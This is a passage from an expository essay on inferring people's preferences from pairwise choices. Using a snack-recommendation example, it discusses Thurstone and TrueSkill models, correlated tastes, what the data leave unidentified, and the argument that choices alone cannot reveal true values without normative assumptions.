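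The proof is involved, but the case of equal means is simple. Suppose chocolate, fudge and crisps have the same average utility. Choices between any two then split 50–50, whether tastes for the three are unrelated or nearly everyone who likes chocolate also likes fudge. Now suppose people choose from all three, and each utility has a variance of 1. If tastes are unrelated, each snack gets a third of the choices. If chocolate and fudge have a correlation of 0.9 and crisps are unrelated to both, crisps get 45 per cent and the two sweets get 27.5 per cent each, because the sweets appeal to mostly the same people and split their choices.

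Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all three-way rankings uniquely determine the means and covariances, once the origin and scale are fixed. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* explains that a mixture of best-of-three and best-of-two choices is enough to find these probabilities, so people need not rank all three items. For example, the probability that apple beats chocolate and chocolate beats crisps equals the probability that chocolate beats crisps minus the probability that chocolate is the best of the three.

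They also give an algorithm whose data requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of items, which is close to the best possible. But the bound on this requirement contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of each ordering of any three items. Three items have six orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound therefore describes how the requirement grows but is useless for deciding how many people to ask.

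In practice, the benefit was modest. In one set of tests, the models were given a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. On a data set in which every respondent had ranked ten kinds of sushi, the correlated model trained on three-way choices was right 68 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for a logistic model without correlations. On film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the two performed about equally. When trained on pairwise choices, the correlated model was right 65 per cent of the time on the sushi data and usually did worse than the logistic model on films. In simulations without any correlations, pairwise training had led the model to infer correlations that did not exist.

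Correlations matter more when a system has to choose a menu. When the menu had room for two kinds of sushi, the logistic model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which had the broadest appeal. The model trained on three-way choices replaced one of the tunas with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate and which appeals to those who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on this second menu.

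### Linked choices and known features

The theorem considers only the proportion of people who choose each item in a pair. An app usually also knows which choices came from the same user, and this can reveal correlations between tastes that the proportions don't. Suppose every user in the example of three equally popular snacks chooses between chocolate and crisps, then between fudge and crisps. Ignoring momentary noise, 67 per cent of users will choose the same way both times (both sweets, or crisps twice) if tastes for the three snacks are unrelated, and 90 per cent will if tastes for chocolate and fudge instead have a correlation of 0.9. In both cases, each question taken separately splits users 50–50.

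Momentary noise weakens this signal but doesn't remove it. If the noise is independent from one answer to the next and has a known variance of 2β², the covariance between a user's noisy valuation differences in two comparisons is δ₁ᵀSδ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the feature differences. That covariance can be determined from the rate at which answers agree, and with enough different pairs of comparisons, so can S in every direction in which items differ. The alternating procedure uses this information when it computes one posterior from all of a user's choices. But a user who repeats an answer out of habit also produces agreement, which the procedure will wrongly attribute to a difference in taste.

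The simulations in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* support this. With strongly correlated utilities and equal means, the model trained on unlinked pairwise choices was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A matrix-factorisation model trained on ratings linked by user reached 78 per cent, close to the 79 per cent for the model trained on three-way choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues add that matrix factorisation needs many observations per user, which a new app won't have.

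Known features can also make it possible to distinguish a varied population from a uniform one, even with one choice from each of many anonymous users, if the gaps in sweetness differ between pairs. Compare the population with m = 1 and S = 0.75 to one in which everybody has a weight of 0.85 on sweetness. In both, 73 per cent of people take a snack that is one unit sweeter than the alternative. If it is three units sweeter, 84 per cent take it in the varied population and 96 per cent in the uniform one, because the varied population includes people who dislike sweetness.

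This works only if the linear model is right and the noise is the same for every pair. It fails altogether when the average weights are zero, because every pair then splits 50–50 whatever S is. In tests on real films, even with feature vectors that a language model produced from descriptions, the pairwise version was still 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the three-way version on every data set. Such vectors are long, so they probably restrict the possible correlations much less than two or three hand-picked features would.

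### When some comparisons go unrecorded

A user can compare two snacks only after noticing both. Popular items therefore appear in far more recorded comparisons than obscure ones, and Chen and colleagues warn that exposure may distort a model's estimates of taste. They propose inverse-probability weighting, which gives rare comparisons more weight. A user notices item j with probability πⱼ, which depends on the item's attributes, and is assumed to consider both j and k with probability πⱼπₖ. Each recorded comparison of j and k then counts 1/(πⱼπₖ) times in the likelihood.

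Suppose users notice chocolate and crisps with probability 0.8 each and dried mango with probability 0.1. A choice between chocolate and crisps gets a weight of 1.6, and a choice between chocolate and mango gets 12.5. The chocolate-mango choice counts eight times as much to make up for the many such comparisons that never took place.

If the choice model is correct and exposure is unrelated to the user's tastes, the unweighted fit still approaches the true weights despite uneven exposure. The estimate for mango just takes longer to become accurate, and weighting would only make the estimates noisier. Weighting matters when the model is wrong. Suppose users take chocolate over crisps 80 per cent of the time but mango over pretzels only 40 per cent of the time, and the model treats both as a choice between sweet and not sweet. The model must therefore predict the same figure for both. If 90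 per cent of the recorded choices are between chocolate and crisps, the unweighted fit predicts 76 per cent. Weighting the two kinds of choice equally gives 60 per cent, which is a fairer compromise but still wrong about both.

The correction also assumes that every customer is equally likely to notice a given item. This assumption fails when a recommendation system shows people what they already seem to like, or when customers go straight to the shelf they prefer.

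The wine data have a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues count a customer as preferring one category to another if the customer bought the first and never bought the second, and they treat a pair as observed whenever the customer bought exactly one of the two. Their estimated probabilities therefore measure buying patterns, and a customer who never came across Chilean wine counts as having rejected it. Reweighting can't turn that into a real comparison. The published results also don't show how much the weights helped, because they include no unweighted version of the model. A retailer that built its prior from these records could conclude that people dislike the wines it seldom shows them, and would then start with that belief about every new customer.

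## What pairwise choices leave undetermined

Suppose the records are complete and users choose exactly as Thurstone's model assumes, by true utility plus random error. Suppose too that the app can repeat every comparison without limit, and so learn the exact probability of each choice. Much of what value learning needs would still not be identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

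### The zero point and the unit

In Thurstone's formula, Φ((u(A) − u(B))/(√2·β)), adding 100 to the utility of every snack leaves the difference unchanged, and multiplying every utility and β by 10 leaves the fraction unchanged. The user therefore chooses the apple 76 per cent of the time whether the utilities are 2 and 1 with β = 1, 102 and 101 with β = 1, or 20 and 10 with β = 10. Asking about more pairs of snacks would not distinguish these cases.

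The starting mean of 25 and the β of 25/6 on the Xbox Live scale are therefore conventions, like the zero and the degree on a thermometer. Choices can identify the gaps between utilities in units of β, and the ratios between those gaps. If the chocolate leads the crisps by twice as much as the apple leads the chocolate, that stays true whatever scale the designer chooses. In the linear model, choices can show that sweetness matters twice as much as crunch, but not the absolute size of either weight.

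The lack of a zero point matters when the app has to decide whether to serve a snack. Choices between snacks don't show whether the user would rather have the best of them or go without. A designer can fix this by adding "no snack" to the options and setting its utility to zero.

Supplying the unit is harder. Suppose one user chooses the apple over the chocolate 76 per cent of the time and another chooses it 99 per cent of the time. If β is 1 for both, the second user's preference is 3.3 times as strong. But the second user may have the same utility gap as the first and a β of 0.3, which also gives 99 per cent. In that case the second user chooses more consistently, perhaps because they pay more attention, but doesn't want the apple any more than the first user does. If only one apple is left, we can't tell from their choices who would gain more from it.

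The procedure for learning a prior from earlier users has this problem because it assumes the same β for everyone. If users have identical tastes and differ only in how consistently they choose, the procedure treats that difference as one of taste and estimates a positive S when the correct value is zero.

Prices partly solve this problem. If the snacks have prices, the app can divide the weight on sweetness by the weight on a pound saved. This cancels β and gives the amount the user would pay for one unit of sweetness. But a pound may matter much more to one user than to another, so two users who would pay the same amount may still differ in how much they care about sweetness.

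### How mistakes measure a gap

A user who never makes a mistake takes the apple over the chocolate every time, whether the gap in utility is 0.01 or 100, so only mistakes carry information about the size of the gap. For this reason, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) finds that when a system learns one set of weights from several people, called teachers, and can choose whom to ask, the less reliable teacher is often the better choice. Each teacher has a known reliability, which multiplies the difference in utility inside the logistic curve, so a more reliable teacher makes fewer mistakes. (The paper writes this reliability as β, the reverse of β's meaning as noise.)

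Their simulation had 21 teachers, with reliabilities evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. In each of 100 runs, the system asked 100 questions about random pairs. One version chose the teacher whose answer it expected to reduce its error the most. It learned the weights more accurately than versions that always asked the most reliable teacher, picked a teacher at random, or always used a reliability of 1. On average, it asked reliable teachers first, who quickly establish which of two restaurants is better. It asked less reliable ones later, when it was mainly uncertain how much better the preferred restaurant was.

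Under the Gaussian model, a single choice carries the most Fisher information about the size of the utility gap between two options when the person is unreliable enough to pick the worse one about 6 per cent of the time. If mistakes are much rarer, the system may have to ask hundreds of questions before one occurs. If they are much more common, the choice rate stays near 50 per cent and barely changes with the gap.

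Barnett and colleagues also prove that, with random questions, the belief converges to the true weights if every reliability is positive and finite. Choices still leave the unit of utility undetermined, because the proof takes the reliabilities as given. Only the product of reliability and gap affects a choice, so a system that assumes a reliability of 2 when it is really 1 will infer gaps half their true size. The proof also assumes that all the teachers share one utility function. Barnett and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, and a snack app couldn't safely make either.

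### How the error curve affects the answer

The sizes of the inferred utility gaps also depend on the assumed shape of the error distribution. Suppose a user chooses an apple over chocolate 76 per cent of the time and over liquorice 99 per cent of the time. Under the normal curve with β = 1, the two gaps are 1.0 and 3.3, a ratio of 3.3. Under the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, they are log(0.76/0.24) = 1.15 and log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, a ratio of 4.0. Both models reproduce both choice rates exactly, so the rates alone don't determine how many times larger the liquorice gap is.

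A third comparison can help tell the curves apart, because utility gaps have to add up. The normal curve predicts that the user will take the chocolate over the liquorice 94.7 per cent of the time, and the logistic curve predicts 96.9 per cent. Distinguishing these predictions would take several hundred repetitions of that choice, plus enough of the other two to fix their rates precisely. With unlimited choices and a catalogue with snacks at every level of utility, the requirement that gaps add up would determine the whole curve apart from its unit.

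That conclusion assumes that the choice probability depends only on the difference in utility. In Guo and Sanner's model, it also depends on the number of attributes in which two items differ, because the noise grows with that number. If the apple differs from the chocolate in one attribute and from the liquorice in eight, the same 76 and 99 per cent imply that the utility gap between the apple and the liquorice is 9.3 times the gap between the apple and the chocolate.

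In *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025) try to infer both the curve and the players' strengths from match results. Their function b(x, y) gives the probability that a player of strength x beats a player of strength y, and it need not depend on x − y alone. The algorithm starts from a guess at b, computes a belief about each player's strength, refits b to those beliefs and repeats, much like the alternating procedure for learning a prior.

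Without further restrictions, the problem has no unique answer. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell prove that one can always rearrange the strengths and adjust b so that every set of results keeps the same probability. For example, one could reverse the order of the strengths and change b so that the player with the lower number is more likely to win. They therefore impose strong assumptions. One version of the method requires b to be smooth and to rise with the player's own strength. The other represents b with a small neural network and penalises large weights. Both treat strengths as percentiles, so a strength of 0.7 means the player is better than 70 per cent of the others.

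In a test on 1,024 simulated players with 64 matches each, both versions came close to the true b for four quite different choices of b. The two versions also agreed well with each other on 11 real data sets. The inferred curves for human games resembled one another, and so did those for dominance contests between animals. The true curve is unknown for the real data, and Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell say the model is presumably misspecified there. Still, agreement between two versions with such different assumptions is some evidence that the curves reflect the data.

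Inferring the curve can also change the shape of the belief. In 2024, the tennis player Flavio Cobolli beat much stronger players and lost to weaker ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the belief about his strength must have a single peak. With the inferred curve, the belief had several peaks, allowing for both a strong player with some bad luck and a weaker one with good luck. TrueSkill's Gaussian belief has only one peak, so it couldn't represent this, or similar uncertainty about a snack that sometimes beats the user's favourites and sometimes loses to things they hardly like.

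Under the percentile convention, the method doesn't measure utilities. An app could use it to learn how often a user takes a snack at the 90th percentile over one at the 50th, but not how much more the user values the first. The simulated test used 32,768 match results. No single user will make that many snack choices, so an app would have to pool choices from many users, which creates another ambiguity.

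### What a 60 per cent share can mean

If 60 per cent of recorded choices favour the apple over the chocolate, every user may take the apple six times in ten, or 60 per cent of users may always take the apple while the rest always take the chocolate. A single utility function fitted to these choices shows a mild preference for the apple in both cases, which is badly wrong about every user in the second case.

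Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, develops a test for pooled choice shares that allows for differences between people. One of the paper's two data sets comes from an earlier experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. They took KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 per cent. If everyone shared one utility function and the probability of a choice depended only on the utilities of the two snacks, the last figure should have been at least 84 per cent.

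One explanation is that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare, so choices between them are noisier. The other is that people have different tastes. Si describes a population that reproduces all three figures even though each person always chooses the same way. In it, 58 per cent rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3 per cent rank KitKat first and M&M's last, and 39 per cent rank fruit snacks first. That 39 per cent consists of 23 per cent who prefer KitKat to M&M's and 16 per cent who prefer M&M's to KitKat.

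For three snacks, we can test whether differing tastes could explain the choices by adding the rates for three comparisons arranged in a circle (KitKat over M&M's, M&M's over fruit snacks, fruit snacks over KitKat). Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with either one or two of these statements, so the total for any mixture of such people lies between 1 and 2. Here it is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81. If a group instead chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, the total would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and differing tastes alone couldn't explain the choices.

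Si applied the corresponding conditions to every set of three, four and five snacks. Si also calculated how often each model would fit randomly generated choice rates, because fitting the data doesn't support a model that would fit nearly anything.

| Model of the group | Sets of three it fails to fit | Sets of five it fails to fit | Random sets of five it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared utility function | 41.8% | 99.0% | 0.002% |
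| One shared utility function, some pairs harder to compare | 4.0% | 26.4% | 11.7% |
| Differing utility functions, all pairs equally easy | 0% | 0% | 4.8% |

The model of differing tastes fits the snack data better than the model of hard comparisons, even though it accepts fewer random patterns. The second data set, with 192,000 judgements of which distorted image looked more like an original, gave a similar result, with differing perceptions failing to fit only 0.7 per cent of the sets of five. Si also provides a statistical test that allows for sampling error. But the snack data cover only 31 people, so a choice rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and moderate departures from the model could go undetected.

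The test does not resolve the original ambiguity about the 60 per cent. It separates differing tastes from differences in how hard the pairs are to compare, but the people in its "differing tastes" model may also waver. Si proves that, with up to six options, a population with fixed rankings can produce any set of pairwise shares that a population of people who waver and have differing tastes can.

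Three other snacks from the same data illustrate this. In each pairing, 58 per cent of the group chose M&M's over fruit snacks, fruit snacks over Reese's, and Reese's over M&M's. At least two different populations would produce these shares. In the first, three equal groups rank the snacks in this circular order, each starting with a different snack, and everyone takes the snack they prefer 74 per cent of the time. In the second, everyone always takes the snack they prefer, but 74 per cent of people are spread equally over those three rankings and 26 per cent are spread equally over the three reversed ones. Pooled shares can't distinguish the two populations, just as they can leave the correlations between tastes undetermined.

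Asking the same person a question repeatedly can help show whether a split in a group's choices comes from differing tastes or from inconsistent answers. In the second part of the snack experiment, each participant said ten times whether they preferred a given snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For both fruit snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 participants gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of those 26 always preferred the fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to the M&M's, and six always had the opposite order. So differing tastes account for much of the split in this group, unless people were repeating their first answer.

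### Estimating the average of a divided group

Many systems need only one utility function for a whole population, and developers of language models usually fit one to everyone's pooled choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that the result can differ badly from the average of the users' utilities. In a version of their example, an alternative is worth 0 to everyone, while 70 per cent of users value an option at 1 and the other 30 per cent value it at −10. The option's average utility is −2.3. Under the logistic model, the first group chooses the option 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. Users therefore choose it 51 per cent of the time overall, and the pooled fit gives it a positive utility. Replacing −10 with −1,000 would make practically no difference to the fit.

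The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a strong preference and an enormous one produce almost the same choices. For a linear utility with Gaussian feature differences, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled estimate has the same direction as a weighted average of the users' θ. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over their choices, where p is the probability of one of the two answers. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, the users who choose most consistently get the least weight.

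The example depends on everyone's errors being equally large. If the 30 per cent instead value the option at −1 and make unusually small errors, they will still almost never take it, but the average utility is 0.4 and the pooled fit gets the sign right. The choices don't distinguish the two cases, so an average utility across people is defined only after someone decides how to compare their units.

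Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that does not try to recover the sizes of the gaps. They assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, as in a Gaussian population, so the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in each pair. Their sign estimator picks the utility function whose order agrees with as many individual choices as possible, counting every disagreement equally. With enough data, it recovers the order of the average utilities or, in the linear model, the direction of the average θ but not its length. The guaranteed error falls only with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

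To test the method, they had GPT-4o-mini play 200 personas based on survey answers from real people. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, it estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other. They fitted a linear utility to each persona, treated the average as the truth and simulated choices from it. With 200,000 simulated choices, the angle between the estimated and true average θ was 63 degrees for the standard fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The standard fit ranked about 12 per cent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used the users' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups.

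The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some violations of it, but not all. In the 70 and 30 per cent example, the option wins 51 per cent of the choices, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the standard fit.

### What the prior fills in

Bayes' rule returns a mean and a variance for every utility, even when the data can't determine them. The prior supplies whatever the choices leave open, without any warning in the output.

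Benavoli shows that if a user never makes mistakes, the posterior is the prior restricted to utilities consistent with the user's choices. Suppose the utilities of the apple and the chocolate have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. After the user picks the apple once, the apple's utility minus the chocolate's has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.85. A million more picks of the apple change neither number. If the prior variances are 100 instead, the same picks give a mean of 11.3 and a standard deviation of 8.5. Benavoli notes that the prior variance can't be identified from the choices and sets it to 1.

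With more snacks, the posterior can become very narrow for the same reason. Suppose the user's flawless choices have ranked all 500 snacks. Under independent standard normal priors, the utility of a snack in the middle of the ranking has a standard deviation of only about 0.06, and the favourite's expected lead over the runner-up is about 60 times the expected gap between two neighbours in the middle. Under a uniform prior, like the percentiles that Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell use, all these gaps have the same expected size. The choices are identical in both cases, so the differences come entirely from the shape of the prior.

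Assumptions about similarity can also lead a system to assign high confidence to a comparison the user never made. In Benavoli's running example, a simulated person called Alice compares room temperatures. After 19 comparisons, a Gaussian process model left it unclear whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it gave a probability close to 1 that she did, although neither set contained that pair. The extra answers ruled out many possible utility functions, but the conclusion also depended on a kernel that gives nearby temperatures similar utilities.

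Noisy choices reduce the dependence on the prior without removing it. Suppose the app sets β to 1 and gives the apple and the chocolate prior variances of 1. Unlimited choices between them determine the difference between their utilities exactly but give no information about the sum, so the variance of each utility never falls below 0.5.

A designer can check for this dependence on the prior by refitting the same choices with four times the prior variance. The estimated gap would hardly change for a user who takes the apple over the chocolate 76 per cent of the time across thousands of afternoons, but under Benavoli's model it would double for a user who never makes mistakes. The first user's estimate still depends on β, and doubling β would double it.

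## Inferring true preferences when only choices are observed

Refitting the same choices under a wider prior or a different β still assumes that the user takes whichever snack seems better at the moment. Without that assumption, we can't tell from choices even which of two snacks the user values more. An app that knows the order can often serve the right snack without knowing the unit of utility or the exact error curve, but it can't do much without the order.

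### What further matches can check

Herbrich and colleagues checked TrueSkill's ratings against the results of games, which is the right check because the purpose of a skill rating is to predict wins. *Extensions of the TrueSkill Rating System* describes the aim of such a system as inferring a ranking of players from noisy comparisons between them, and a ranking that predicts those comparisons well achieves that aim.

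TrueSkill gives a low rating to a player who loses every game on purpose. The rating works for matchmaking because the player keeps losing, but it would mislead a coach who wanted to know how well the player could play, and more matches of this kind wouldn't help. To infer ability from results, the coach has to assume that players try to win.

If a value-learning app predicts that a user will take the apple 80 per cent of the time and the user does, the result confirms a prediction about choices. It doesn't show that the user values the apple more, and observing more choices would test only the prediction. Developers of language models face a similar problem. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers train reward models to classify annotators' preferences accurately, but want a language model that behaves well.

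### Different utilities, same choices

Two unknowns lie behind any record of choices. One is the utility function. The other is the choice rule, meaning whatever turns the utilities into choices, including the user's habits, biases and slips. The argument that choices don't determine utility goes as follows:

1. The app observes choices and nothing else.
2. Many pairs of a utility function and a choice rule give every possible choice the same probability.
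3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed choice. When two pairs agree on every probability, that ratio is always 1, so their odds never change.
4. As between such pairs, the app's conclusion about the user's utilities therefore rests on its prior over pairs.

Benavoli and Dario Azzimonti accept a version of this in passing when they write that a utility function can be learned from choices under some assumptions about how rationally the person chooses.

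The TrueSkill update shows how this happens. In the earlier worked example, the user picks an apple over a chocolate bar, and both snacks start with the Xbox Live settings. This user could be a maximiser, a minimiser or a creature of habit. A maximiser takes the snack with the higher momentary valuation, as TrueSkill assumes. A minimiser has utilities −u instead of u and takes the snack with the lower momentary valuation. A creature of habit feels a pull towards each snack, unrelated to its value, and takes the snack with the stronger pull at that moment. The pulls have the same prior and the same random errors as the maximiser's valuations.

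| Assumed user | Apple's mean utility | Chocolate's mean utility | σ of each | Chance of an apple tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 29.2 | 20.8 | 7.19 | 76% |
| Minimiser | 20.8 | 29.2 | 7.19 | 76% |
| Creature of habit | 25 | 25 | 8.33 | 76% |

For the minimiser, picking the apple shows that D was below zero. The system removes the half of the Gaussian above zero, and each mean moves by the same 4.2 points in the opposite direction. For the creature of habit, the update changes the estimated pulls and leaves the belief about utilities unchanged. All three accounts gave the first pick a probability of 50 per cent, and they will also give the same probability to every later choice in the catalogue.

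Suppose the system starts by giving the maximiser a probability of 90 per cent, the creature of habit 9 per cent and the minimiser 1 per cent. No number of picks changes these percentages. Averaged over the three accounts, the apple leads the chocolate by 7.5 points after the first pick, but the lead would be zero if the system had started with a third on each. TrueSkill puts 100 per cent on the maximiser, so its output never shows that the lead depends on the starting probabilities.

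We can rightly reject the hypothesis that the user is minimising their utility, but only because of what we know about people in general, since this user's choices provide no evidence against it. The hypothesis that the user chooses out of habit is harder to dismiss, because plenty of people eat the same breakfast for years without being especially fond of it.

Some habits affect how often a user switches between options. A user who takes the apple 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will switch snacks between one afternoon and the next 32 per cent of the time. Someone who mostly repeats yesterday's choice will switch much less often, so a long record could rule out independent errors. But a maximiser whose appetite drifts slowly from week to week would produce the same long runs. Richer data can eliminate particular pairs of utility function and decision process, but other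 pairs will always fit.

### Knowing everything the user would do

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines a natural plan for value learning. A system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions along the way. He considers it a major advantage that researchers can start on this now, with applications people already care about.

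The "easy" version of the problem assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. According to the discussion of the essay, Christiano's problem is the same as Shah's ambitious value learning under those two assumptions. A snack app with these resources would have data on what the user would choose on every possible afternoon, including a hot Tuesday after a bad meeting, but it would still need a way to infer what the user wants.

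Christiano links the difficulty to the goal of finding a policy better than the one the system learns from. As Shah also points out, the system has to treat some of the user's choices as mistakes to improve on the user, and predicting every choice perfectly doesn't show which ones are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which plays the role of utility here, and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. They assume the system already knows the person's complete behaviour, so it can learn nothing more by watching. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output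 the behaviour in question, like the creature of habit.

Researchers had already found two other ambiguities in learning rewards from behaviour. One is that behaviour doesn't fix the reward function's zero point or unit, but this doesn't change what the person should do. The other is that a single environment may not reveal all of a person's preferences, which can be solved by observing someone who acts optimally in enough environments. The ambiguity from unknown mistakes does matter, and more environments don't remove it, because the planner can ignore the reward function in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

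They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much loss this ignorance can cause. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose either the apple or the chocolate is worth a point more to the user, but the app doesn't know which. If it always serves the same one, it could lose a point a day. If it tosses a coin each day, it loses half a point a day on average in either case, and no other policy has a better worst case. Even after observing the user's choices perfectly for a lifetime, the app would have no safer policy than a coin toss unless it assumed something about how the user chooses.

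*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's two authors, makes the argument informally. It describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour one theory over the other, but this doesn't matter to a physicist, because both give the same predictions. The difference between the maximiser's and the minimiser's utilities does matter for an app that serves the snack with the highest utility, because it would serve apples on the maximiser's and chocolate on the minimiser's.

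A reader's comment below the post gives a less artificial example. One system might infer that a coffee drinker wants to drink less coffee but drinks it by mistake, while another might infer that people want heroin but mistakenly never try it. Either theory can fit everything people do, given a suitable model of human error.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

By Occam's razor, general relativity should start with a higher probability than the angel theory, because the angels add nothing to the predictions. Perhaps a value learner should likewise favour the simplest pair that fits the user's choices.

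Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. In a prior built on this measure, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability. They find three pairs that are close to the simplest possible, all of them useless:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just outputs what the person does.
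- The person is perfectly rational, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do at each moment and 0 for anything else.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they in fact do, and always picks the worst option available.

A snack app that assumed the user was perfectly rational would infer that every chocolate they chose was exactly what they wanted that afternoon, so it could reproduce the user's choices but never improve on them.

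Even an elegant theory of human bias could not make a sensible pair much simpler than the three useless pairs. Any program that outputs a sensible pair also determines the user's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the useless pairs. Shortening the description of the sensible pair therefore shortens theirs too.

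Armstrong and Mindermann think that a sensible pair is much longer, because it must also record which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. One of their examples is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is, and even why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Researchers found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, and in another study some participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture supported by these examples, while the claim about the useless pairs has a proof.

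The minimiser poses a separate problem. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a double negation, so the maximiser of u and the minimiser of −u have nearly the same complexity. Even a small difference could matter, since if the double negation added ten bits, the prior would favour the maximiser by 1,024 to 1. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and in some languages the minimiser has the shorter description. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negation are short, and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

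### Assuming that errors average to zero

TrueSkill assumes that the user aims for the better snack and that the errors in their valuations average to zero. If so, enough choices will reveal the order of the utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this kind of assumption too strong, because people depart from rationality in systematic ways, which biases the inference.

Whether the errors average to zero depends on how the designer defines u. If u is the average of the user's valuations at the moment of choice, much as TrueSkill treats skill as a player's average performance, the errors average to zero by definition. But u then includes the effect of the chocolate poster beside the user's desk. If u is what the user really values, the assumption that the errors average to zero is an empirical claim about people, and it is false if the poster makes chocolate seem better than it is. The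 designer can't tell from the choices how large that effect is, just as with the photographs of sweet snacks.

A better form of question can remove some errors. Boroomand and Wright (2025), in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, argue that numerical ratings often fail to capture true preferences, partly because people interpret rating scales differently, so they learn from pairwise comparisons instead. Comparisons avoid the problem of a user who never gives more than three stars, but a user who overvalues chocolate will do so in comparisons too.

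Randomising the layout also helps. If a user tends to take the snack on the left, the app can put each snack on the left half the time, and the bias will roughly cancel. This works because the app can change a snack's position without changing the snack. But randomisation can't show whether a craving for sugar is part of what the user values or an error the app should correct, because the app can't separate the craving from the sugar.

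### Modelling known biases

A designer can build specific biases into the choice rule instead of relying on errors to cancel out. A standard example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit worth v that arrives after d days has a present value of v/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience.

Suppose a chocolate bar gives the user 6 points of enjoyment when they eat it. An apple gives 3, plus 5 the next day because the user feels better. With k = 1, a user choosing a snack for today values the chocolate at 6 and the apple at 3 + 5/2 = 5.5, so they take the chocolate. When they order for the same day next week, the chocolate is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and the apple 3/8 + 5/9 = 0.93, so they order the apple. A model with one fixed utility per snack can explain this reversal only as random error. The discounting model explains both choices, and its undiscounted totals imply that the apple, with 8 points,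 is better for the user than the chocolate, with 6.

In 2015 work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach, using Bayesian inference to infer a person's preferences while identifying biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Their models also allowed for false beliefs. A user who walks past a full fruit bowl may dislike fruit or may think the bowl is empty, and the two explanations imply different utilities.

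In an experiment, Evans and colleagues gave people the same choices as their model and asked them to infer the underlying preferences. The participants, like the model, explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. This is good evidence that such models capture how people interpret one another, but much weaker evidence that the interpretations are correct, because the experiment only tests whether the model agrees with people.

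The discounting model also assumes that today's chocolate is the mistake and that the apple order is closer to the user's real interests. The mistake could instead be the apple order. Perhaps the chocolate really is worth 6 and the apple 5.5, but when ordering a week ahead the user underestimates how much they will enjoy the chocolate and values it at 5. This explanation produces the same two choices but implies that the app should serve chocolate. Choices at other delays won't distinguish the two explanations if the forecasting error can grow with the delay in whatever way fits the data.

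Armstrong and Mindermann call judgements like this normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. Their theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation. If so, a value learner could try to use the same ones, though people's disagreements about rationality suggest there is no single set to copy.

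### Decisions under uncertainty

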